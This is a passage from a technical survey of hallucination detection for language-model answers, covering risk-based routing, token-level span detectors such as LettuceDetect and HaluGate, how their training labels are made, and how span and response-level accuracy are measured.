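On test questions, HalluciBot was right 69.5% of the time, with a recall of 82.6%, a precision of 70.3% and an F1 of 76.0%. Calling every question risky would give an F1 of 74.4%, nearly as high, because 59% of the test questions were risky. HalluciBot flagged about 70% of the questions, and about a third of those it passed as safe were risky. That is lower than the 59% overall, but an operator who skipped checks on the "safe" questions would still miss many risky ones.

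The labels limit it further because they describe the mistakes of GPT-3.5. A current generator would get far fewer of these questions wrong, and would miss different ones. A fifth of the risky test questions had only one wrong answer out of six, possibly because of an unlucky rewording. About 94% of the test questions were multiple-choice and none came with a passage, so the test provides almost no evidence about answers based on a grounding context.

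HalluciBot can change how the generator works, which is an advantage over any method that reads the answer. If a question looks risky, the software can retrieve documents first. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 92% of questions that came with a passage and 56% of those that came with neither a passage nor options, although these were partly different questions. When Watson and colleagues switched the tag on 948 risky questions from "no passage" to "passage", HalluciBot predicted that 60% of them were safe, but they didn't measure whether the answers improved by as much.

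### Using risk to choose a detector

Predicted risk can also determine how thorough a check should be. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposes Adaptive Detection Routing (ADR), which chooses a detector after the generator has answered. (Choosing which generator answers a request is a different kind of routing.) ADR extracts features from the question, the context and the answer, such as the complexity of the question, the subject, the length of the answer and whether it contains numbers or citations. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these into a risk between 0 and 1, which selects one of three detectors:

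| Predicted risk | Detector | Extra LLM passes | Share of responses | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Self-evaluation: the generator rates its confidence in each of its claims | 5 | 35% | 0.688 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Self-consistency: the generator answers again and the detector measures agreement | 5 | 25% | 0.638 |
| Below 0.4 | Entailment check: a small classifier judges whether evidence supports each claim | 0 | 40% | 0.584 |

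60% of responses need five passes and the rest need none, so the average is three. Using self-evaluation on every response would take five, so ADR reduces the number of passes by a factor of 5/3, or about 1.7. Cherif reports an AUROC of about 0.634 for ADR, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation, and describes this as a 7.8% decrease. But guessing scores 0.5, so ADR loses more than a quarter of self-evaluation's advantage over guessing.

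The 0.634 is an estimate, and it equals the average of the three detectors' AUROCs weighted by their shares of the responses:

0.35 × 0.688 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.40 × 0.584 ≈ 0.634

This calculation doesn't account for which responses go to which detector, so it can't show that routing by risk helps. By the same arithmetic, sending a random 60% of responses to self-evaluation and the rest to the entailment check would get 0.646 at the same cost. Self-consistency costs as much as self-evaluation and does worse overall, so it isn't clear why ADR uses it.

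The true figure could be well below 0.634. Most of the entailment check's scores are above 0.9, whether or not the answer is correct, while most self-consistency scores are between 0.1 and 0.3. If an operator compared the two detectors' scores directly, the "low-risk" answers would look like the worst hallucinations. Each detector would need its own threshold, or its scores would need to be rescaled.

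The benchmark is also a poor test of risk prediction. It contains 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) to questions from three datasets. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on one dataset, 74% on another and 2.5% on the third. Ranking the answers only by source dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.91, far higher than that of any of the detectors. A risk classifier could therefore score very well only by recognizing multiple-choice questions. Cherif also trained the classifier on the full benchmark results, so the routing shares come from answers it had already seen.

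ADR's idea still makes sense if risk varies a lot between requests and good detectors are expensive, because it uses them where errors are likely. But the evidence so far supports only the claim that ADR reduces cost.

### Prompt, sentence or risk

| Basis of the decision | When it can run | Cost of deciding | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (Sentinel) | Before the answer | One encoder pass, about 12 milliseconds | Skips a whole answer because the request didn't look factual |
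| Sentence (Claimify, Google) | Once the sentence is complete | From a fast classifier to several LLM outputs per sentence | Skips a claim that looks like advice, opinion or speculation |
| Risk from the question (HalluciBot) | Before the answer | One encoder pass | Skips a wrong answer to a question that looked easy |
| Risk from question, context and answer (ADR) | After the answer | Under 50 milliseconds, plus the chosen detector | Gives a wrong answer to the weaker detector |

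Wrongly deciding that a prompt or question needs no fact-checking is the most damaging mistake, because every error in the answer then goes unchecked, whereas wrongly skipping one sentence still allows the others to be checked. Selecting by sentence also handles mixed requests, such as a bedtime story followed by the real construction dates of a tower. A prompt classifier would have to either check the story along with the dates or skip both.

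Sentence selection, however, can easily take more work than it saves. Claimify would generate about 49 LLM outputs just to select sentences from an average Copilot answer, so there is little point in putting it in front of a detector as fast as HaluGate's. LLM-based selection makes more sense when each claim needs a web search or a human reviewer. A risk score also helps reviewers, because even a rough ranking lets them start with the riskiest answers.

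Because the detector takes so little compute, the best policy is probably to check every answer that has a grounding context, unless the prompt clearly asks for invented content. A small sentence classifier could then hide flags on greetings and other sentences that make no claim. The classifier would only need to run on flagged sentences, and the operator could log the hidden flags to see whether any marked real errors.

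## Token-level detection: marking the unsupported words

To locate an error within an answer, rather than just flag the answer for checking, a detector has to compare the answer with its grounding context word by word. Most token-level detectors treat this as *token classification*. They take the context, question and answer together as input and give each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported.

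### How a token classifier works

HaluGate Detector, the model that does this job in vLLM's pipeline, reads one long sequence of tokens. A start marker comes first, then the context, the question and the answer, with a separator after each. An encoder turns the n tokens x₁, …, xₙ into n vectors (lists of numbers):

h₁, …, hₙ = Encoder(x₁, …, xₙ)

ModernBERT-base, the encoder inside HaluGate Detector, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer updates each token's vector with information from other tokens through *attention*. The vector for "1950" can therefore reflect that the user asked for a construction date and that the record gives 1887-1889. If the record had given 1950, its vector would be different.

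A linear layer then converts each vector into two scores, sᵢ for "supported" and uᵢ for "unsupported":

(sᵢ, uᵢ) = W hᵢ + b

W is a grid of 2 × 768 numbers and b holds two more. As in HaluGate Sentinel, softmax turns the scores into a probability, here the probability that token i is unsupported:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(uᵢ))

If "1950" gets s = −1.6 and u = 1.9, then p = 6.69 / (0.20 + 6.69), or about 0.97. The linear layer has only 1,538 of the model's roughly 150 million parameters, so the encoder does nearly all of the comparison between answer and context.

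Training needs a label yᵢ for every answer token, 1 if it is unsupported and 0 if it is supported. The *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −(1/|A|) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], summed over the tokens in A

where A is the set of answer tokens. An unsupported token that scores 0.97 adds 0.03 to the sum, and one that scores 0.30 adds 1.20. Context and question tokens have no labels and add nothing, but training still changes how the encoder reads them, because the answer's vectors depend on them. If they counted as supported tokens, they would swamp the answer. The contexts in RAGTruth are almost three times as long as the answers on average.

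The detector keeps the answer tokens whose probability exceeds the threshold and joins consecutive ones into spans. The table below shows this for the words "in 1950 and stands at 500 meters tall in Paris" from the Eiffel Tower answer. The scores are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | in | 1950 | and | stands | at | 500 | meters | tall | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
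| p | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Above 0.8 | | yes | | | | yes | | yes | | |
| Above 0.5 | yes | yes | | | | yes | yes | yes | | |

At HaluGate's default threshold of 0.8, the detector returns three spans: "1950", "500" and "tall". The wrong height is split in two because "meters" scores just below the threshold. At LettuceDetect's threshold of 0.5, the detector returns two spans, "in 1950" and "500 meters tall". The height is now a single span, but the date span includes the word "in", which isn't an error.

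Lowering the threshold flagged more words but produced fewer spans, so the number of spans is a poor measure of how many errors an answer contains. Spans break up because the linear layer scores each token separately, and nothing forces neighboring tokens to get the same label. A simple remedy would be two thresholds, such as 0.8 to start a span and 0.5 to extend it to adjacent words.

### How annotators labeled RAGTruth

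The formulas work for any set of labels, so what a detector learns to flag depends on who labeled its training data and how. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a human-labeled dataset by Niu and colleagues. The dataset's 2,965 inputs are 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 business records and 943 news articles.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six models' answers on one page and highlighted the unsupported spans. Two annotators labeled each answer, and if they disagreed considerably, the answer got a third review.

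They also gave each span one of four types. A *conflict* contradicts the source, while *baseless information* adds something the source doesn't contain, and either can be evident or subtle. For example, a wrong number is an evident conflict, and replacing a term with one that implies a different severity is a subtle one. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. Kovács and Recski ignored the types and trained LettuceDetect with only the labels "supported" and "hallucinated".

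*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) found that only 5.4% of the characters in RAGTruth's question-answering test answers, and 2.9% in its news summaries, are marked as unsupported. A detector that never flagged anything would label over 94% of the characters correctly, so training can easily push the scores for unsupported tokens too low. Some developers compensate by giving these tokens more weight in the loss.

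The answers in RAGTruth are also old, as all six models date from 2023. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are weak by current standards, wrote almost 90% of the 7,664 answers that contain a marked span. The two strongest models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote only 807. Newer models probably make subtler mistakes, so a detector trained on RAGTruth may well miss more of them.

### From early detectors to HaluGate

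Token-level detection predates ChatGPT. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for machine translation and summarization. In one of the paper's examples, a translation replaces "Mike" with "Jerry" and adds the word "happily", which has no basis in the original.

The researchers had no labeled training data, so they created their own. They removed words from a correct sentence and had BART, a model that fills gaps in text, complete it without seeing the source. They then compared the two versions and labeled every word BART had changed as a hallucination. Some of these labels are wrong, because BART sometimes fills a gap with a synonym. Detectors trained on this data reached an average F1 of about 0.6 on words that humans had labeled.

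*Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to retrieval-augmented generation. It starts from a version of DeBERTa-large, an encoder with 440 million parameters, that was already trained as an *entailment check*, a classifier that decides whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Luna reuses the classification layer for each token of the answer, so that a low probability of "supports" marks a hallucination.

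Their main problem was length. In a standard encoder, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the work. Luna therefore splits a long context into windows of 512 tokens, each of which also contains the full question and answer. The obvious way to combine the windows is to ask whether each one supports the answer, but this causes false alarms when the evidence is scattered. Belyi and colleagues use the sentence "Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791", where one window supports the first part and another supports the date. With invented probabilities of support:

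| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington, D.C., the capital of the US" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| "was founded in 1791" | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

No single window supports the whole sentence. Luna takes the highest value for each token across the windows, then the lowest of those values across the answer:

P(hallucination) = 1 − min over tokens (max over windows of the token's support)

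Here that gives 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, so the sentence passes.

Because Luna takes the highest value across windows, every extra window is another chance for an unsupported word to look supported by accident. If the question and answer take up 150 tokens, a 16,000-token context needs about 45 windows. If each window had an independent 2% chance of wrongly supporting a false date, the date would be marked as supported about 60% of the time. Luna also can't recognize that a claim is supported if the evidence has to be combined from two windows.

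Luna's accuracy dropped on long legal contracts. Its performance was 13% lower on contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than on contexts under 5,000, and 32% lower on contexts above 16,000. For a version that judged whole answers instead of tokens, the drops were 21% and 44%.

LettuceDetect, from February 2025, reads the whole context at once. Its encoder, ModernBERT, accepts 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the original BERT, and reduces computation by having some layers compare each token only with nearby ones. RAGTruth inputs have a median length of 741 tokens and a maximum of 2,632, so more than half would exceed BERT's limit, but all fit within the 4,096 tokens that Kovács and Recski allowed. A token in the answer can therefore draw on evidence from any part of the context. LettuceDetect scored well above Luna on RAGTruth, but only LettuceDetect was trained on that dataset, so it is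 unclear how much of the improvement came from the encoder.

Longer inputs still have to be *truncated*, or cut to fit, and the effect depends on what the software cuts. Suppose a tool returns a long list of landmarks with the Eiffel Tower near the end. If the software trims the context, the tower's record disappears and the detector may flag "Paris, France" along with the wrong date. If it trims the end of the whole sequence, it removes words from the answer, which comes last. Those words get no score, so they look the same as words that passed. A careful operator would record every truncation and label the response as unverified.

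HaluGate Detector follows LettuceDetect's design, with the smaller ModernBERT and the higher threshold. vLLM reports a median time of 45 milliseconds for this stage, rising to about 125 milliseconds for a 4,000-token context and 365 for a 16,000-token one. A 16,000-token context is twice ModernBERT's limit, so the software would have to split or shorten it.

vLLM also tried a classifier with five labels, including "contradiction" and "fabrication", which would have marked a word and explained the problem in one step. Its F1 was only 21.7%, and vLLM concluded that token classification can't distinguish why something is wrong. HaluGate now leaves that to a separate entailment check. The conclusion seems too strong, though. Kovács and colleagues had one encoder find the spans and a second classifier assign each whole span to one of three categories. Given the correct spans, the second classifier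 chose the right category 82% of the time. Labeling whole spans may simply be easier than labeling tokens one by one.

### Labels without annotators

Word-level human labels are expensive, and RAGTruth covers only three kinds of task. A large model can supply the labels instead. Belyi and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo label about 75,000 training answers for Luna, but only sentence by sentence. If any part of a sentence lacked support, every token in it counted as unsupported. The Eiffel Tower answer is a single sentence, so "Paris, France" would have been labeled a hallucination too.

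*raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1*, by ZaandaTeika, describes how RAGHal reuses the RAGTruth training answers but replaces the human labels with span labels from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model first marks unsupported spans, then reviews them with a stricter prompt under which it may remove marks but not add them. For summaries, an entailment check also deletes marks on text that the article supports. ZaandaTeika then trained the larger ModernBERT on the 14,633 answers that remained.

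RAGHal's F1 for whole answers is 78.2%, against 79.2% for LettuceDetect, which has the same architecture but was trained on human labels. The gap for spans is larger, at about four points, which suggests that human labels help more with marking where an error starts and ends than with deciding whether an answer contains one. RAGHal still relied on some human labels. The prompt for question answering included five human-labeled examples, and ZaandaTeika used the human-labeled test set to decide when to stop training, which probably raised the scores slightly.

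Another approach is to create the errors on purpose. Kovács and colleagues start with a correct answer and ask a model for a small replacement, such as "1899" for "1889". Software makes the replacement, so it can label exactly which characters are wrong. It discards an edit if the original text occurs more than once in the answer, if the change is too large, if an invented name already appears in the evidence, or if the new text gives the error away with a word such as "incorrect". About half of the attempted edits to code pass these checks. The method produced 74,285 examples, half of them with errors.

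Correct code often calls functions defined outside the supplied files, and a detector trained on such examples would learn to flag real names. Kovács and colleagues therefore look up the missing definitions and add them to the context.

Niu and colleagues warned that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. The results of LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a detector that Kovács and colleagues trained on both kinds, show some sign of this. Its span-level F1 is 0.87 on answers about software documentation that were edited to add errors, and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the hallucinations are natural. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels, since an edit has exact boundaries, while two human annotators often disagree about where a span ends.

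### Detectors that write out the spans

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B is a generative model with two billion parameters. It takes the user's request, the context and the answer as input, up to 32,768 tokens in total. It quotes each unsupported span in the answer and assigns it a category: contradiction, fabricated reference (a name or section that doesn't exist in the context) or unsupported addition. It also assigns each span one of 13 subcategories, such as "temporal" or "numerical". For the Eiffel Tower answer, a correct output would list "1950" as a temporal contradiction and "500 meters" as a numerical one.

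Running it requires serving a generative model with the exact prompt used in its training. But it reached a span-level F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for an encoder that Kovács and colleagues trained on the same data.

The model writes the spans as text without giving their positions, so software has to search for each one in the answer. The sample code in the model card, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, always picks the first match. If an answer correctly uses "1950" once and later repeats it in error, the code marks the correct use. If the model misquotes the answer, the search fails, and the sample code doesn't handle that case. The spans also come without probabilities, so an operator can't make the detector stricter by moving a threshold.

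The card also shows that span boundaries are uncertain. It gives two ways to run the same example. The context says only that Paris is the capital of France, and the answer adds "Its population is 2 million." One listed output marks the whole sentence as "numerical", and the other marks only "2 million" as "claim".

A generative detector can also propose a fix. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 90,000 synthetic examples to detect a hallucination, mark its span and correct it in one run.

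Both of these designs learn by imitating correct outputs. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Their model has four billion parameters. It reads the source and the answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with a list of spans without categories. The score is the F1 of the overlap in characters:

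reward = 2 × (correctly marked characters) / (marked characters + truly unsupported characters)

For an answer with no unsupported words, an empty list scores 1. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the unsupported words "1950" and "500 meters" total 14 characters. Marking "in 1950" and "500 meters" scores 28/31, or 0.90, while marking only "1950" scores 0.44. Marking the whole 82-character sentence scores 0.29, so the model can't do well by flagging everything.

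The training method compares several attempts at the same example and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt at a hard example scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Dong and colleagues solve this with a larger teacher model, which points out flaws in the reasoning and provides a guiding question but must not reveal the answer. The smaller model then tries again for a reduced reward, so that it also learns to succeed without help.

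The teacher is used only during training. SOPO's span F1 on RAGTruth is 63.3%, compared with 60.2% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the teacher was allowed to reveal the answer, F1 fell to 61.7%, apparently because the model overfit the training examples. SOPO needs human span labels to compute the reward, and its reasoning during training averaged about 1,700 tokens per attempt, many times the length of a typical answer.

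### Measuring the influence of the documents

If a word in an answer comes from the documents, removing the documents should change how a language model processes that word. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea without needing access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. It runs any *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on the answer, which may have come from a closed model such as GPT-4.

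The open model reads the answer twice, once after the question and documents and once after the question alone. For each answer token, CORTEX subtracts the model's final vectors:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

A small change suggests that the documents had little to do with the word. But a word can also depend on them indirectly. If an answer correctly copies two dates and then calculates the years between them, the result follows from the earlier words of the answer. CORTEX therefore computes a second vector, which subtracts the influence that arrived through those words:

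cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over earlier answer tokens j

where αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. A small neural network, which Furumai and colleagues trained on labeled tokens, turns Δhᵢ and cᵢ into a score. Because it sees the full vectors, it can learn from the direction of a change as well as its size. This matters for contradictions, since a record that says 1887-1889 should strongly affect how a model reads "1950".

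A final step smooths the scores so that neighboring tokens tend to get the same label. It assumes that the label stays the same from one token to the next with a fixed probability, 0.993 in the token-level tests, and recalculates each token's score from the whole sequence. This joins fragments such as "500" and "tall", but it can also remove short errors. Entering and leaving an unsupported span divides the odds by (0.993/0.007)², or about 20,000, so a single wrong word between two clearly supported ones would need an original score above 0.99995 to stay above 0.5. With these settings, CORTEX is better suited to finding long invented passages than short errors such as a wrong year.

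CORTEX's main result is an *average precision* of 0.59 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B as the open model. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would get about 0.05, and the best competing method got 0.46. Smoothing accounts for a good part of the lead, since CORTEX got 0.53 without it.

Furumai and colleagues describe CORTEX as the first token-level method designed for retrieval-augmented generation, but Luna and LettuceDetect came earlier. The paper compares CORTEX only with other methods that use a model's internal signals. A comparison with LettuceDetect would be more useful to an operator, who could run that much smaller model instead of passing every answer twice through a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

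### Hidden words and missing documents

Yamada and Arase observe that a faithful word is usually predictable from the source. Their detector hides the answer's tokens one at a time and looks for the source token whose vector best matches the gap. If even the best match is weak, it flags the hidden token. It outputs a score for each word and the source word that matched it, which helps a person check the flag. For example, it matched the word "threshold" in one answer with "a certain value" in the source.

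The method requires labeled spans for training and one pass through the encoder for every token in the answer. On RAGTruth's questions, it found 82.7% of the unsupported text, more than LettuceDetect, but only 40.9% of what it flagged was unsupported. It also missed most contradictions because of its design, finding just 14% of the text in evident conflicts. For example, the Eiffel Tower record contains a construction date where one belongs, so the gap left by "1950" would probably match it well, and the method would miss the error.

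Other detectors use no documents. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenHD, a detector for mathematics, where a careful reader can find a mistake from the problem and the solution alone. TokenHD reads both and scores every token of the solution. To make the training labels, Min and colleagues had four other models mark the errors in each solution, then averaged the marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a trusted set. The labels are fractions instead of zeros and ones.

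On a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest TokenHD model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 of 64% on the tokens of faulty solutions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger and one of the four models that supplied the labels, had an F1 of 55%. But TokenHD flagged 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, or about 15 tokens in a 300-token solution, while QwQ-32B flagged 0.2%.

*Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) also does without labels and measures how much the probabilities of generated tokens vary. Neither method can replace HaluGate. Without the record, a detector could flag "1950" only if it had learned the right date in training or the generator's probabilities had shown uncertainty, and models often assign high probability to wrong answers.

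The designs also differ greatly in the work they need for each answer:

| Detector | What it reads besides the answer | What it returns | Work for a 150-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, HaluGate Detector | Context and question | Score per token | One pass through a small encoder |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Context and request | Spans with categories | A 2-billion-parameter model writes a short list |
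| SOPO | Context | Spans | A 4-billion-parameter model writes its reasoning and a list |
| CORTEX | Documents and question | Score per token | Two passes through a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Yamada and Arase | Source text | Score per word and a matching source word | 150 passes through a small encoder |
| TokenHD | Question | Score per token | One pass through a model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |

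A small token classifier, like the one vLLM chose, is a good choice for a router that checks answers while users wait. It is fast, takes the evidence as input, and has a threshold the operator can adjust. Speed matters much less when a developer tests models offline, so a slower generative detector could be better there if its spans are more accurate.

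## How the accuracy of detectors is measured

Kovács and Recski report an F1 of 79% for the larger version of LettuceDetect. vLLM reports 59% for token-level detection in HaluGate, which uses the same design. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. Evaluators can count tokens, characters or whole answers, and the same detector can score well by one count and poorly by another.

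### Several scores for one prediction

In the Eiffel Tower answer, the correct marks, which researchers call the *gold spans*, are "1950" and "500 meters". If a detector marks only "1950 and", it has found the wrong date, added a harmless word and missed the wrong height.

The usual span score compares characters. If G is the set of character positions inside the gold spans and P is the set inside the predicted spans, then

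precision = |G ∩ P| / |P|

recall = |G ∩ P| / |G|

span F1 = 2 × |G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

where G ∩ P contains the positions that are in both sets and the bars mean the size of a set. *Token F1* uses the same formulas but counts tokens. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the overlap by everything that is in either set, |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|. *Response-level F1*, also called example-level or case-level F1, treats each answer as one item and counts it as flagged if the detector marks anything at all.

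| Score | Gold | Predicted | In both | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span F1 | 14 characters | 8 characters | 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Token F1, one token per word | 3 tokens | 2 tokens | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| IoU | 14 characters | 8 characters | 4 | | | 0.22 |
| Response level | hallucinated | flagged | | | | correct |

The response-level verdict would also be correct if the detector had marked only "Paris", which the record supports.

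Token F1 depends on how the software splits text. If it splits "1950" into "19" and "50", the same prediction scores 0.57 instead of 0.40. Counting characters instead of tokens avoids this. For a single answer, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks predictions in the same order as F1 but gives lower numbers. Comparing one paper's IoU with another paper's F1 would make the first detector look worse than it is.

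Small boundary errors lower span F1 most when the span is short. If the gold span is "5" and the detector marks "5 million", span F1 drops from 1.0 to 0.2. Dong and colleagues cite a drop of this size as a reason that training on this score is unstable.

Researchers also have to combine the scores of many answers. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the characters across all answers before dividing, which gives long spans more weight. Suppose a detector finds an invented sentence of 200 characters in one answer and misses a four-character error, "1950", in another. Its combined recall is 200/204, or 98%, although it missed one of the two errors. Averaging the recall of the two answers would give 50%.

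Clean answers need special treatment because they have no gold spans. When character counts are summed across answers, a clean answer that the detector leaves unmarked contributes nothing, and one that it marks lowers precision. Dong and colleagues' training reward instead gives the full reward for an empty prediction on a clean answer. Min and colleagues report two numbers, F1 on faulty answers and the share of tokens left unflagged in clean ones. In practice, this format is the easiest to interpret because it reports false alarms on clean answers separately.

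A detector can do well on whole answers while marking mostly the wrong words. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini directly for unsupported spans, it got a response-level F1 of 0.73 and a span-level F1 of 0.08. When Kovács and colleagues ran LettuceDetect-large on answers from coding assistants, a kind of text absent from its training data, it got 0.68 at the response level and 0.17 at the span level. Half of those answers contained an error, so flagging every answer would have given a response-level F1 of 0.67.

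### Why one design scores both 79% and 59%

The LettuceDetect paper contains both figures. Kovács and Recski scored the same model on the RAGTruth test answers by response and by character overlap:

| LettuceDetect-large | Response-level F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 70.2% | 64.4% |
| Overviews of businesses | 88.5% | 60.0% |
| News summaries | 59.7% | 44.6% |
| All answers | 79.2% | 58.9% |

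vLLM describes its 59% only as F1 "on the hallucinated class", without giving the unit or the test set. It adds that the detector misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false. LettuceDetect-large's span results match this closely, with a recall of 54% and a precision of 65%. The 59% is therefore probably this result or a very similar measurement.

If so, it may not describe HaluGate as it runs by default. The smaller LettuceDetect, which matches HaluGate Detector in size, has a span F1 of 55.4%, and HaluGate's higher threshold should raise precision and lower recall. "Nearly half of hallucinations are missed" would also be misleading, because the 46% is a share of unsupported characters. By response, LettuceDetect-large misses 22% of the answers that contain a hallucination. (The gate's 96.4% accuracy isn't comparable with any of these figures, since it counts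 prompts.)

The gap between the two scores is largest for the business overviews, at 28 points. About 64% of these test answers contain a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every answer would score 78% by response. Hallucinated overviews also contain more errors, with an average of 2.2 marked spans across all of RAGTruth, compared with 1.2 for hallucinated news summaries. A detector needs to find only one of these spans to classify the answer correctly.

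Whether answer-level or span-level accuracy is the better measure depends on what the operator does when the detector flags an error. Answer-level accuracy is enough if the operator blocks or regenerates the answer, but highlighting errors for a user requires accurate spans.

### How token errors add up

A token-level detector flags an answer if at least one token scores above the threshold, so a long answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags each clean token with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that it flags a clean answer of n tokens is

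P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of clean tokens would still raise at least one false alarm in about 26% of clean 300-token answers (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

| Length of a clean answer | Flagged if e = 0.1% | Flagged if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5% | 0.5% |
| 150 tokens | 14% | 1.5% |
| 300 tokens | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 10% |

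To keep false alarms on clean 300-token answers at 5%, e would have to be about 0.017%.

Real errors are not independent, because a detector that misclassifies a phrase tends to flag several neighboring words, which together cause only one false alarm. At a token error rate of 0.1%, about 26% of clean 300-token answers would have a false alarm if the errors were independent, but only about 6% would if the wrongly flagged tokens came in runs of five. An operator therefore can't work out from the token error rate alone how many answers the detector will wrongly flag.

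LettuceDetect-large's precision and recall imply that it flags about 10% of the clean answers in RAGTruth's test set. If token errors were independent, a token error rate of only 0.07% would produce that result for answers of around 150 tokens. At the same rate, the detector would flag about half of clean answers of 1,000 tokens. This is an extrapolation, because the answers in RAGTruth average 131 words and the longest has 632. But an operator whose models write long reports shouldn't expect the false-alarm rate measured on RAGTruth. It is safer to set the threshold using clean answers of the length that the service produces.

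### A detector that reads another model's hidden states

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, but it also depends on how the test is set up. The most detailed evidence comes from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which tests a new detector and LettuceDetect on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Two of the paper's three authors also built LettuceDetect.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a language model's *hidden states*, the vectors the model computes for each token. Most earlier probes for hallucination read the hidden states of the generator, the model that wrote the answer, so they need retraining for each generator and can't be used with closed models. Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate model, the *observer*, which processes the context, question and finished answer in one pass without generating text.

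The software takes the observer's vectors for the answer tokens from a layer near the middle of the network and averages them into one vector. It puts the components on a common scale and compresses them into a list of 512 numbers, x. *Logistic regression*, a weighted sum that a standard curve turns into a probability, then gives

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training fits the 512 weights in w and the constant b to 15,090 RAGTruth answers, each labeled by whether it contains any unsupported span. The compression limits overfitting. Without it, the probe on the largest observer separated its training answers almost perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 0.80 on the test set. Stronger *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, worked about as well as compression.

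The detector averages the middle layer's hidden states over the answer. In tests on part of the training data, averaging gave an AUROC at least 0.10 higher than reading a single token near the end of the answer, and the middle layer gave an AUROC 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the last layer.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Time per answer on a data-center GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
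| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe, 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large blended with the larger probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

The blend is a weighted average: 0.45 times LettuceDetect's highest token score plus 0.55 times the probe's score. It does clearly better than either detector alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes. The probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect-large, as measured by AUROC, but has a lower F1 at the default threshold, so the better detector can depend on which metric is used.

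Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight 0.45 by looking at test results. Equal weights would give nearly the same AUROC but an F1 of 0.804 instead of 0.820. They also report scoring about 944 configurations on this test set, which usually inflates the best result. They estimate that this inflation is small, about 0.002 AUROC.

When the researchers asked the observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the observers' AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the probes. The hidden states evidently contain information that is missing from the observers' replies. This is only weak evidence against LLM judges in general, since the observers are small, older models and the researchers tried a single prompt.

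The results by task show where the probe helps:

| Task | LettuceDetect-large | Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer |
|---|---|---|
| Business overviews | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| News summaries | 0.746 | 0.838 |

Nearly all of its advantage comes from summaries. Summaries may be harder for LettuceDetect because they rephrase their source more freely, while an overview of a business often repeats values from its record. On HaluEval, a different benchmark, probes trained on RAGTruth reached 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, so an operator can't assume the gain on summaries will carry over to other documents.

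The probe also can't replace token-level detection, because it returns one score for the whole answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, only the LettuceDetect half of the blend could flag "1950" specifically.

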